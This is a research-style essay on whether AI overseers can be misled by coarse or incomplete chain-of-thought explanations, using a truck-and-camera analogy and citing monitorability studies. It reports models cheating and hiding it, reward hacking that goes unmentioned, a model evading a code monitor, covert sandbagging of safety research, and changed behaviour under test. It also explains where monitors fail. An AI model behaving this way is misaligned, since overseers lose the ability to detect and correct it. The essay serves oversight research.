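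Reasoning written before an action can sometimes show whether a model overlooked a rule or concealed breaking it. AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it, so the model can't simply have overlooked the rule. This doesn't prove concealment, because a model may believe the rule doesn't apply. According to The Decoder, Claude Mythos Preview sometimes recognized a rule but treated its own case as an acceptable exception. When the reasoning is missing, as it usually was for Opus 4.7, an overseer has little basis for deciding which happened.

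Developers have since replaced all five models. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is welcome, but an overseer can't tell from the lower rate whether the models now disclose the cheating that remains.

### When the overseer summarizes too

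Overseers also shorten what they read. A monitor that reviews an agent's actions and reasoning may pass on only a label or a summary. This kind of monitoring is getting harder, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

In 2025 Anthropic described hierarchical summarization, a method it developed to monitor models that operate a computer. A language model summarizes each interaction, then summarizes those summaries to give an overview. The method can reveal harm that is visible only in the aggregate, such as a click farm, where each click on an advertisement looks harmless by itself.

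One crossing with a heavy load and the camera off could be a mistake, but over 100 trips the truck's route with a heavy load always matched the camera's status. An overview comparing these trips would be better evidence about the truck's policy than a full record of any one of them.

But the overview can show this only if the summaries of individual trips mention the camera. If each of three levels of summary keeps that detail 90 percent of the time, it reaches the overview only about 73 percent of the time (0.9³). A summarizer that treats the camera as irrelevant on one trip will probably do so on all of them, in which case recording more trips won't help.

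The wording of the overview also matters. "The truck complied with the weight limit on 98 of 100 trips" gives the overseer a reason to open the records of the other two. "The truck generally respects the weight limit" is shorter and also true, but an overseer could easily read it without checking any records.

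## Whether coarse explanations can hide unsafe reasoning from overseers

An overseer who reads only that the truck "generally respects the weight limit" may never learn about the overweight crossings. Four premises make up the argument that this could also happen with far more capable agents whose overseers are trying hard to prevent it.

1. The overseer relies on a coarse account of the agent's decisions.
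2. What makes a decision unsafe can lie in the detail that the account drops.
3. The agent can do the relevant reasoning without it appearing in the account.
4. Nothing else the overseer can see reveals the problem in time.

If all four conditions are true of the same decision, the overseer will miss it. But if an agent writes nothing about an obviously dangerous choice, or writes openly about one that looks innocent from outside, the overseer could still catch it.

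A stronger version of the argument is that not all such gaps will be accidental. If developers reward an agent for accounts that look good, training will favor accounts that leave out whatever looks bad.

### What the overseer relies on

Customers usually see a summary of an agent's reasoning or only its final report, so premise 1 is true of them. Developers see far more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a monitor that reads the model's inputs, chain of thought, actions and outputs whenever the model uses tools. Inside the company, the monitor can page a person who can stop the work.

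Even this monitor relies on a coarse account, because it reads the chain of thought and not the activations. OpenAI relies heavily on the chain of thought. When Astra came out, The Stack quoted Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, as writing that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

The monitor also reads the agent's actions, and a single action can reveal a mistake or a broken rule without any explanation. If the log shows an overweight truck on the bridge, the overseer can see the problem. But UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists unsanctioned strategies, along with mistakes and unauthorized actions, among the things that monitoring should detect. A single action seldom reveals a strategy, such as keeping to the weight limit only when someone is recording. To detect a strategy, the overseer needs either the agent's reasons or a long run of its actions.

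### What the missing detail can contain

An overseer who took the truck's explanation at face value would count no violations at all, despite its 98 percent fidelity.

Fidelity does limit how much such an explanation can hide. If an explanation implies that an agent never commits a certain violation, every actual violation is a wrong prediction. So if f is the explanation's fidelity and v is the share of decisions that are violations,

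v ≤ 1 − f

With a fidelity of 98 percent, at most 2 percent of trips can be hidden violations, and the truck's violations reach that limit. At the same fidelity, a fleet that made a million trips could have 20,000 hidden overweight crossings. If an agent might do something disastrous once in a million decisions, fidelity would have to be above 99.9999 percent to rule that out. Measuring fidelity that precisely would require testing millions of decisions, and the result would mean little unless those decisions included the rare situation.

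The limit applies only to actions. On the 18 heavy trips with the camera on, the truck took the long road because a breach would have been recorded. The explanation predicts all 18 routes correctly, so even a perfect fidelity score would not reveal that reason.

In 2019 Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed in *Fairwashing* that someone could exploit this kind of gap on purpose. They started with models whose decisions were unfair by a standard measure, then found simple sets of rules that agreed with most of those decisions but looked fairer. A company could therefore conceal discrimination by showing an auditor a readable explanation with a high fidelity score. The study isn't evidence about what agents do, because a person picks the explanation and the models were simple classifiers. But the method works for a general reason. Many explanations can agree with a model about equally often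 while getting different cases wrong, so whoever picks the explanation can choose the one whose errors make the model look best.

Overseers could decide in advance which details an explanation must keep. This works for known hazards. For example, the bridge's owner can insist on seeing the load of every truck that crosses. It works less well for factors nobody has thought of, since few people listing road-safety details would include whether a camera was on.

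Premise 2 requires only that the missing detail can matter, which is hard to deny. The disagreement is over whether an agent could do much harm with reasoning that never appears in its explanations, and whether anything else would reveal that reasoning.

### Reasoning that has to pass through text

The best-known reply to premise 3 builds on Korbak and colleagues' argument that a Transformer has to write down part of any reasoning too long to fit in its layers. Many of the most harmful things an agent could do are difficult enough to need reasoning that long, so a monitor that reads the text has a chance to catch them.

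As a simplification, suppose each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers can do exactly one reasoning step. A chain of 1,000 dependent steps would then take at least 24 tokens, so intermediate results would have to pass through text at least 23 times.

Those 23 results don't have to be incriminating. A model working out how to get away with an overweight delivery could write down each route's length and the depot's closing time without writing down its decision to break the weight limit. The reply guarantees that a monitor has something to read, but not that the text contains the unsafe part.

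The reply would also fail if a model could disguise its reasoning as text about something else. So far this seems not to have happened. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text.

The reply doesn't apply to short reasoning, such as the truck's choice of route. The protection it offers therefore depends on how much reasoning a model can do before it has to write any down, and that amount changed sharply in 2026.

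### Problems solved without written working

To measure this, researchers make a model answer immediately, with no chain of thought (CoT), and look at how long people need for the tasks it can do. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the typical time a person takes on tasks that the model gets right half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks. It estimated a horizon of about three minutes for frontier models such as GPT-5.5 and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

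Astra went far beyond that trend. On December 2, AISI, which tests leading models before release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that many properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes.

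*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar result with a wider range of tasks. It put Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because few of the tasks were hard enough to show Astra's limit. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. At one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to 15 would take about 2.3 years, and going from 3 to 40 would take about 3.7, but Astra came out within five months of the end of their data.

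These minutes measure how hard a problem is for a person, not how many steps the model takes. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes looking for an idea that the model recalls at once, and a model that saw similar problems in training would have even less to work out. Mathematics may also be a poor guide to other unwritten reasoning, such as planning a way around a safeguard. Still, the lowest estimate for Astra is higher than the figure for any earlier model, and a person could make the truck's decision in seconds.

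One commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* worried that a model could repeat this unwritten thinking any number of times during a long task. The limit on layers still helps. Many short bursts of hidden reasoning don't add up to one long burst, because each can build on the last one's conclusion only through text or through an action whose result the model reads. But a model could still make a hidden choice at each step, which is all the truck example requires.

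Ordinary improvements in language models seem to have caused much of the change. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. The researchers tracked how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what goes into one.

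Better pretraining improved reasoning without a chain of thought. The usual measure of pretraining is perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that appeared at position i. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is (1/16)^(−1/2) = 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

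Lower perplexity plausibly goes with more unwritten reasoning, because pretraining rewards models for reasoning without writing. To predict the token after "36 + 59 =", for example, a model has to do the sum before it writes anything. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation and called on all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. The correlation could partly reflect the general growth of models, which improves many things at once. But if lower perplexity itself leads to more unwritten reasoning, developers unintentionally make reasoning harder to read whenever they improve perplexity, the most basic measure of a language model.

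OpenAI also found that some architectural changes help models reason without writing. draganover mentions reports that Astra is a looped Transformer, which runs its layers more than once for each token. In the simplified example, running 42 layers three times would allow 126 steps per token, so 1,000 steps would need only 8 tokens instead of 24. Redwood Research has proposed that outside evaluators verify developers' reports of how many dependent steps their models can take between readable points, including for models used only internally. Overseers would then know how much reasoning could stay hidden, though the models would be no easier to monitor.

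Reinforcement learning and text written by other models affected the other measure because they could give models more control over their chains of thought. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. As recently as March, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor.

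Premise 3 is therefore true of short reasoning, and much more reasoning now counts as short than at the start of 2026. The premise still seems false of reasoning so long that the model has to write some of it down, provided it writes down the part that matters.

### Measuring what a monitor catches

Premise 4 is about the rest of the evidence. A record of the truck's load and route would reveal an overweight crossing afterward, but only a check of the planned route before departure would protect the bridge.

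*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), an OpenAI paper, introduced tests of how much monitors can work out from different kinds of evidence. One model does a task, and a monitor answers a question about what that model did. The testers know the right answer, so they can count the monitor's mistakes.

| Type of test | What the monitor has to work out | An equivalent for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change made by the testers, such as a planted hint, affected the answer | Did the camera affect the route? |
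| Process | Which steps the model took, on a task with few possible solutions | Did the truck compare the load with the limit? |
| Outcome-property | Whether the result has a certain property, such as code that games its tests | Did an overweight truck cross the bridge? |

The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 20 of 100 runs. A monitor's true positive rate is the share of those 20 runs that it flags, and its true negative rate is the share of the other 80 that it does not flag. The table compares five hypothetical monitors.

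| Monitor | Violations flagged, of 20 | Innocent runs cleared, of 80 | Share of runs judged correctly | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 80 | 80% | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Flags everything | 20 | 0 | 20% | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 10 | 40 | 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Reads actions only | 10 | 76 | 86% | 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48 |
| Reads actions and reasoning | 18 | 72 | 90% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

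A monitor that flags nothing can still judge most cases correctly if few are unsafe, but its g-mean² is zero because it catches none of the unsafe ones. A monitor that relied on the truck's explanation would never flag a trip, so it would judge 98 percent of trips correctly and have a g-mean² of zero.

A monitor with a high score can still raise many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose the last monitor in the table watched the truck, which breaks the limit on 2 trips in 100. In every 100 trips, it would flag an average of 1.8 of the 2 violations and 9.8 of the 98 other trips, so only about one flag in six would be correct. The score also treats every violation as equally serious, and testers can calculate it only where they already know which runs were violations. They can't calculate it in everyday use, where some violations may go undetected.

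*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors did better when they could read a model's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor. It found leading models generally but not perfectly monitorable. Giving a weak monitor more computing time helped it monitor a stronger model, and helped more when it could read the stronger model's reasoning.

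*Monitoring Monitorability* also describes a trade-off developers could use. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match the ability of a bigger model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. How much reasoning stays hidden therefore depends partly on how much developers are willing to spend. Competition discourages this spending, because a developer that paid more for readable reasoning would be selling the same ability at a higher price.

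### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran these tests on Astra without asking it to hide anything, and compared it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the monitor.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Monitors that saw everything also did worse at most lengths, even though monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did better with Astra. This suggests that the reasoning used to supply much of the evidence.

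Most of the gap came from the length of the chains of thought. Astra's were shorter and often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, and Astra more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. On several tests, including one with impossible coding tasks, the gap mostly disappeared when the researchers compared long chains of similar length. This fits the results on unwritten reasoning, because a model that can do more reasoning without writing it down can work with shorter chains of thought.

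On two tests, Astra was still harder to monitor when the chains of thought were equally long. One involved destructive actions, and the other health questions in which the patient offered an opinion. The testers' changes shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent arguments for the new ones. This is more worrying than short reasoning, because an overseer can see that a chain of thought is empty and treat the decision as unexplained, but gets no such warning when a complete argument leaves out the real influence. The dispatcher is in the same position when the truck gives the weight limit as its reason.

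Astra's wording also made a difference. In short chains on the impossible coding tasks, it often described a workaround as ordinary code organization, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing a constraint. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate. Astra's description is an example of merging, because "code organization" covers both legitimate tidying and breaking the rules of the task.

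The better results for actions only partly reflect a real improvement. Astra's final answers did acknowledge the planted influence more often on the health questions with a patient's opinion and on one set of science questions. But on some other tests, OpenAI traced the higher scores to problems such as the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol, so those scores don't show that Astra was more open.

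OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can flag many of a model's highly destructive actions from the actions alone, without seeing its reasoning. But other harmful behavior looks like honest error. For example, a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test may act exactly like one that can't do any better.

*Loss of Oversight*, published in May by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. Taylor personally thought at the time that overseers could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things, for example by reading their reasoning or because the systems admitted it. Both methods depend on what the system writes. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behavior is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

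So premise 4 is false for obvious harm, such as deleting a company's data, as long as a monitor can block the action before it happens. It can be true for harm that looks like a mistake or ordinary work.

### Training that rewards good-looking accounts

The stronger version of the argument is about why an explanation would leave out the unsafe part in particular. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, states this problem most clearly.

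In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief might tamper with a camera so that the diamond seems to be there when it isn't. The system's activations may represent the theft even though the footage looks normal. The developers therefore train a second program, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from those activations. They reward it for giving answers that people consider correct.

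Two kinds of reporter could earn that reward. The direct translator reports what the activations represent about the diamond. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. Their answers match as long as the footage is accurate, but differ when someone has fooled the camera, which is when the developers most need the truth.

Suppose we train a reporter to answer "Did the truck break the weight limit?" after each of the 100 trips, and the dispatcher marks the answers. The dispatcher learns of breaches only from the bridge camera and believes the truck never broke the limit, so training would reward the reporter for answering "no" every time.

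| Trips | What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer the dispatcher marks as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | No breach | No | No | No |
| 2 | Breach, camera off | Yes | No | No |
| Total marked correct | | 98 | 100 | |

The human simulator gets the better score because it repeats the dispatcher's mistake. If the dispatcher marks only the 58 trips with the camera on, the two reporters score the same. Which one training produces then depends on something other than accuracy.

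Christiano and colleagues worried that training would often favor the human simulator over the direct translator. The translator has to interpret whatever concepts the guarding system has learned, which could get harder as that system grows more sophisticated. The simulator has to model how people interpret footage, which stays much the same. They considered several ways to favor the translator, such as penalizing reporters that are complicated or slow, but for each one they described a situation in which training could still produce the simulator. They were looking for worst cases, so their argument shows that rewarding convincing answers doesn't guarantee honest ones, but not how often training would produce a simulator.

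A chain of thought isn't normally a reporter in this sense, because developers usually try not to grade it. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes figures from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, based on Google's analysis of a small experimental run in which training did put pressure on the model's reasoning. The figures concern reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

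Over the course of that run, the model seems to have hacked more and mentioned it less. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by a relative 26 percent, while words associated with hacking fell by a relative 61 percent. In a comparable run where the graders couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the pressure on the text probably caused the decline. However, the decline was observed in one small run that was not part of any released model.

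A model can learn to stop stating unsafe reasoning without planning to hide it. If it writes "this passes the tests without fixing the bug" and a grader marks it down, training makes that sentence less likely. The hack still passes the tests, so training does much less to discourage it.

Grading chains of thought during training doesn't always have large effects. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and judged that this probably did little harm to monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

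The stronger version also doesn't seem to explain Astra. OpenAI is fairly confident that there was no significant grading of the chain of thought, yet the model still became harder to monitor, so gaps can evidently grow without anyone rewarding them. The selection argument is probably stronger for answers and final reports, since developers train models to produce answers that people like. Most users rely on these answers and reports to understand what a model did.

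### Ability and inclination

Solving a hard problem without written working shows that a model can keep reasoning out of sight, but there is less evidence on whether it is inclined to use that ability to do harm. When testers told recent models to hide what they were doing, the models succeeded more often than earlier ones, and Astra sometimes tried to avoid monitoring without being told to. 凤凰网 notes that AISI's finding on models omitting things from their reasoning comes from tests with explicit instructions, and that the report gives no figures for how common this is in ordinary use.

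OpenAI reports that Astra is better behaved than its predecessor, Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior. But the number of flags depends on the monitor as well as the model. If a monitor caught 80 percent of one model's violations and 40 percent of another's, the second model would get half as many flags for the same conduct. Different catch rates are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because Astra's actions were easier to judge than Sol's, but a drop in flags is weaker evidence of better behavior when monitorability has dropped too.

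Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that at one of the highest reasoning settings Astra mentioned the possibility of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, 凤凰网 reports.

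Some evidence suggests that models have unwelcome inclinations. The models in AISI's cheating study broke the rules without being asked to. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) discusses a finding that Astra silently did worse on safety research, and presents it as a practical problem for real safety work. Mowshowitz considers such behavior extremely alarming even if the model isn't directly dangerous, because a misaligned system that sabotaged safety research could help produce a misaligned successor. Such underperformance is also close to the worst case for premise 4, because poor research looks much the same whether or not the researcher was trying.

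The argument holds even if agents have no inclination to conceal anything. Astra's reasoning became less informative mostly because it was shorter. If a model makes an unsafe choice and writes nothing about it because it didn't need to, the overseer is just as uninformed as if the model had hidden it. Better evidence that models aren't inclined to deceive their overseers would therefore weaken the stronger version of the argument much more than the original.

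At present, the four premises are most likely to be true together when the unsafe reasoning is short and the action looks ordinary. The 18 heavy trips by the long road meet both conditions. The truck obeyed the limit on every trip, so the monitor had no action to flag, and the truck could act on its reason for obeying without writing it down. The two overweight crossings don't quite qualify, because a monitor that could see the truck's load and planned route would flag them even if the truck gave no explanation.

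## Ways to check an explanation against the finer level

An overseer who doubts the truck's reason for taking the long road can test that explanation against the truck's behavior by asking what the truck would have done with the camera off. Researchers can also measure whether the written reasoning contains the information the answer depends on, or look in the activations for reasons the explanation leaves out.

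### Predicting what the agent would do

In counterfactual simulation, a reader uses the explanation of one decision to predict what the agent would do in an altered situation. The tester then runs the agent in that situation and compares its action with the prediction. As a baseline, a second reader who knows the decision but not the explanation also predicts what the agent would do.

Suppose two readers know that a truck took a heavy load by the long road while the camera was on. Only one has read the truck's explanation, which mentions the load but not the camera. If a tester makes the load light, that reader correctly predicts that the truck will take the bridge, while the other has little reason to expect a change. If the tester instead turns off the camera, the reader with the explanation predicts the long road and is wrong. The explanation can therefore make a prediction worse, since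 someone who hadn't read it might have suspected the camera and been right.

Like other tests that change only the inputs, this one misses any factor the tester doesn't think to change. It also can't expose a false account of the method, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the one when adding.

Hase and Potts (2026) turned this test into a training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. In the method's main version, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the altered question leaves it out.

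1. Run the model on both versions of the question.
2. Give a second language model, the simulator, the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue, and have it predict the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to 10 attempts to make the simulator predict correctly.
4. Train the model toward reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that didn't.

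The training doesn't discourage using the cue. A truck trained this way might still take heavy loads over the bridge, but it would write that the camera was off.

The method improved a monitor's score for detecting a cue's influence by about 35 points. Explaining the test to the model or having it reason for longer helped less. Larger models were no more faithful before the training, but they gained more from it.

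The gain was only 2 points when a language model altered the questions more freely, for example by asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". This result matters more to an overseer, because an agent's real reason may not be on any list of cues. The models' rewrites also succeeded less often with these freer changes, typically about half the time, compared with about 90 percent for cues.

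The improvement also did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer. A model that had learned to report the influence of "the professor suggested B" had not learned to do so for "the professor ruled out B". The training seems to have taught models to report certain kinds of influence more than influence in general.

### Measuring what the reasoning leaves out

A tester who has never thought of the camera can still discover that an explanation based on the load alone is incomplete. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Knowing the load reduces uncertainty about the truck's route from 0.680 bits to 0.094, so the mutual information between load and route is 0.586 bits. The remaining 0.094 bits reveal the gap, which the camera accounts for.

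*Faithfulness as Information Flow* applies this idea to written reasoning. Once someone knows the reasoning, the prompt should reveal nothing more about the answer:

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

Here P is the prompt, A is the answer and C is the chain of thought. The expression on the left is the mutual information between prompt and answer for someone who already knows the chain of thought. If the truck's model wrote down only the load, this value would be 0.094 bits. The tester would know from it that something else in the prompt affected the route, but not that it was the camera.

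The paper calls this condition completeness and adds two others. The reasoning should be enough to predict the answer (sufficiency), and changing the reasoning should change the answer (necessity). A chain of thought that ends "so take the bridge" is sufficient, but it isn't necessary if the model would still have chosen the bridge with different reasoning.

To estimate completeness, the researchers stop the model from looking back at the prompt while it produces the answer, so that it can use only its reasoning. They then compare the answer's probabilities with and without this restriction:

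D = Σ p(a) × log₂(p(a) / q(a))

The sum runs over the possible answers a. Their probabilities are p(a) normally and q(a) under the restriction. Suppose the truck's model normally gives the bridge a probability of 0.9, but only 0.2 when all it can read is "The load is heavy". Then

D = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.95 − 0.30 = 1.65 bits

A value of zero would mean that hiding the prompt made no difference.

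This measure becomes unreliable when a model is nearly certain of its answers, as trained models often are. The researchers therefore prefer to measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token's representation, then compare the total for the prompt tokens with the total for the reasoning tokens.

One test of these measures used two models whose answers had changed because of a hint. Judges had found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 percent. The sensitivity measures ranked Qwen as more faithful, as expected, but the measure of necessity based on hiding the reasoning ranked DeepSeek as more faithful. This is weak support for the sensitivity measures, because a random ranking of two models would be right half the time.

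A pilot study, *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter* (2026), swapped activations to estimate how much the written reasoning influenced the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, many ordinary questions scored close to 0, while some logic problems scored up to 0.56. Prompts that mentioned an audit made signs of manipulation easier to detect in the text, but on many questions the answer still depended little on the reasoning.

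### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proposed rewarding a model when its reasoning makes its own output easier to predict. The model writes 16 chains of thought for each prompt. Before some scaling, the reward for one of them is

ln p(output | this chain, prompt) − ln (average of p(output | chain, prompt) over all 16 chains)

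If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.4 on average, the reward is ln 0.8 − ln 0.4 ≈ 0.69. Vague reasoning that fits every output equally well gets a reward of zero. The method doesn't need a monitor or labels of bad runs.

Anwar and colleagues also prove that reading the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most √(2I) over an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt, where I is the information, in nats, that the reasoning adds about the property being monitored. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Reasoning can also be informative about the output and still useless to a monitor. For example, reasoning that revealed only which lane the truck would use on the bridge would give a monitor no information about the truck's weight.

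In the truck example, if the load and camera determine the route every time, all 16 chains lead to the same output, so the reward is zero whether or not the chains mention the camera. The method can help only when the output varies between attempts at the same prompt, as it usually does for programs and long answers.

Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor.

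- **Shortened reasoning.** Training GPT-OSS-120B to be brief cut its median reasoning on science questions from 886 tokens to 256 without lowering its accuracy. But the score for how much of the necessary reasoning it wrote down fell from 0.89 to 0.74. The new training raised this to 0.86 at 598 tokens, or to 0.81 at 341 tokens with a stronger penalty for changing the model's outputs.
- **Evading a monitor.** Qwen2.5-7B had learned to write code that passed only the visible tests while keeping its reasoning innocent enough to fool a monitor. After retraining, the monitor's accuracy returned to about 79 percent, where it had been before the model learned to cheat. The model also cheated less than it originally had.
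- **Learning from documents.** Researchers had trained a customer-support model on invented documents about a policy of concealing product defects and a monitor that looked for concealment. It denied known defects in 75.7 percent of cases, and a monitor reading its reasoning was right 72.8 percent of the time. After retraining, it disclosed the defect every time and the monitor was always right.

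The last result is less informative about monitoring than it looks, because once the model stopped denying defects, a monitor that labeled every response honest would also have been right every time. The change in the model's behavior is still striking, since no part of the reward referred to honesty.

Another experiment suggests that the method can change what a model does as well as what it writes. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on prompts containing clues that they were tests. Before training, 11.8 percent of the model's reasoning chains mentioned being evaluated. Afterward, the share rose to as much as 28.1 percent or fell to 7.2 percent, depending on the strength of the penalty. Every retrained version complied with far fewer harmful or deceptive requests. The researchers leave open whether the extra mentions revealed existing reasoning or came from this change in behavior. The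 retrained model's reasoning could therefore mislead an overseer who wants to know why the original model acted as it did.

On an undamaged GPT-OSS-120B, the training raised a combined score for readable and complete reasoning from 0.92 to 0.94, but it also lengthened the average chain of reasoning from 1,221 tokens to 1,337. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a December summary of the team's newer results, reports that the method also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses from undamaged models. Taylor and colleagues and OpenAI both expect reasoning to become harder to monitor, so developers of leading models have good reason to try the method.

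### Looking inside the model

A model sometimes chooses its answer before it starts writing, and checks on the text may then find no evidence of the decision. If it chooses while writing, its wording may reveal the decision.

Training for faithful reasoning also helps overseers only if they can rely on the developer to do it. Someone checking another company's agent may not be able to rely on that.

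Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared probes, which read a model's activations, with a GPT-5.2 monitor, which read its chain of thought. They chose nine tasks where reading the chain of thought often isn't enough, and most of the reasoning came from Qwen3-32B. They also tested a simple program that used only word counts.

The main question was how well each method worked out of distribution, meaning on a different kind of material from the examples used to train or tune it. For example, a probe trained on ethical dilemmas might have to judge reasoning about physical objects. The table gives results for eight of the tasks in this harder setting.

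| What the method had to work out | Result |
|---|---|
| Will the model stop reasoning within 100 tokens? | Probes did well, and monitors did worse than chance |
| Will Gemma 3 27B use a command to delete itself in its next reply? | Probes did best, and monitors were moderately above chance |
| Did this reasoning raise or lower the confidence the model later reported? | Every method was close to chance |
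| Did the user's opinion change the answer? | Monitors and probes fell to chance, and word counts held up best |
| Did a professor's opinion change the answer? | One type of probe did best |
| Is this an unusual answer for the model? | Most methods were barely above chance |
| Is this chain of thought unusually long or short for the question? | Monitors and one type of probe did best |
| How certain is the model partway through? | Every method typically did worse than guessing the average |

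The ninth task was to choose which sentences to keep in a shortened chain of thought without changing the model's answer. No method did this particularly well. Dropping a single sentence could affect the answer as much as dropping 95 percent of the reasoning, so even a summary that omits very little may leave out something that affected the answer.

The professor task most closely resembles the truck and its camera. On familiar material, the monitor's g-mean² was 0.77, and the type of probe that reads the whole chain scored 0.60. On new material, the monitor fell to 0.46 and the probe scored 0.67. Random guessing would score 0.25.

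In this task the professor's hint was always correct. When Ivanova and colleagues used hints that pointed to a wrong answer, monitors did almost perfectly, because they could often check whether the model had got the question wrong. Many hint tests use wrong answers, so they may overstate how well monitors would detect influences that lead to sensible decisions.

*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* reports that human reviewers and carefully prompted monitors frequently did no better than chance on these tasks. A combination of all the methods beat the human reviewers on six of the seven.

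The researchers looked for tasks on which monitoring would fail, so these results don't show that it usually does. Probes also had thousands of labeled examples for some tasks, while monitors had a handful or none. And a probe that succeeds may be detecting the model's uncertainty rather than its deference to the user. When the user's opinion changed the answer, the model had usually been less certain throughout, and a program that measured only this uncertainty was competitive with the best methods.

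### Putting activations into words

A probe detects only the property its trainer chose. Some newer methods translate activations into words, which could let an overseer notice a factor nobody had thought to look for.

One way to check an explanation is to use the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, on average, across a large sample of ordinary text. Applying this estimate to a particular set of activations gives a probability for every word in the model's vocabulary. The most likely words indicate what those activations tend to make the model write, immediately or later.

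Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the lens to build a detector called VERITAS, described in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They took pairs of chains that answered the same question, one labeled faithful and the other unfaithful, and divided each chain into five phases. At each layer and phase, they found the words most associated with the faithful chains. They then used a simple classifier to judge new chains by how strongly these words appeared in the activations, where they appeared, and how they changed.

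On one set of questions with misleading hints, faithful chains of thought were associated with words such as "text", "provided" and "assess". On another benchmark, unfaithful chains shifted early to words about explaining and reporting.

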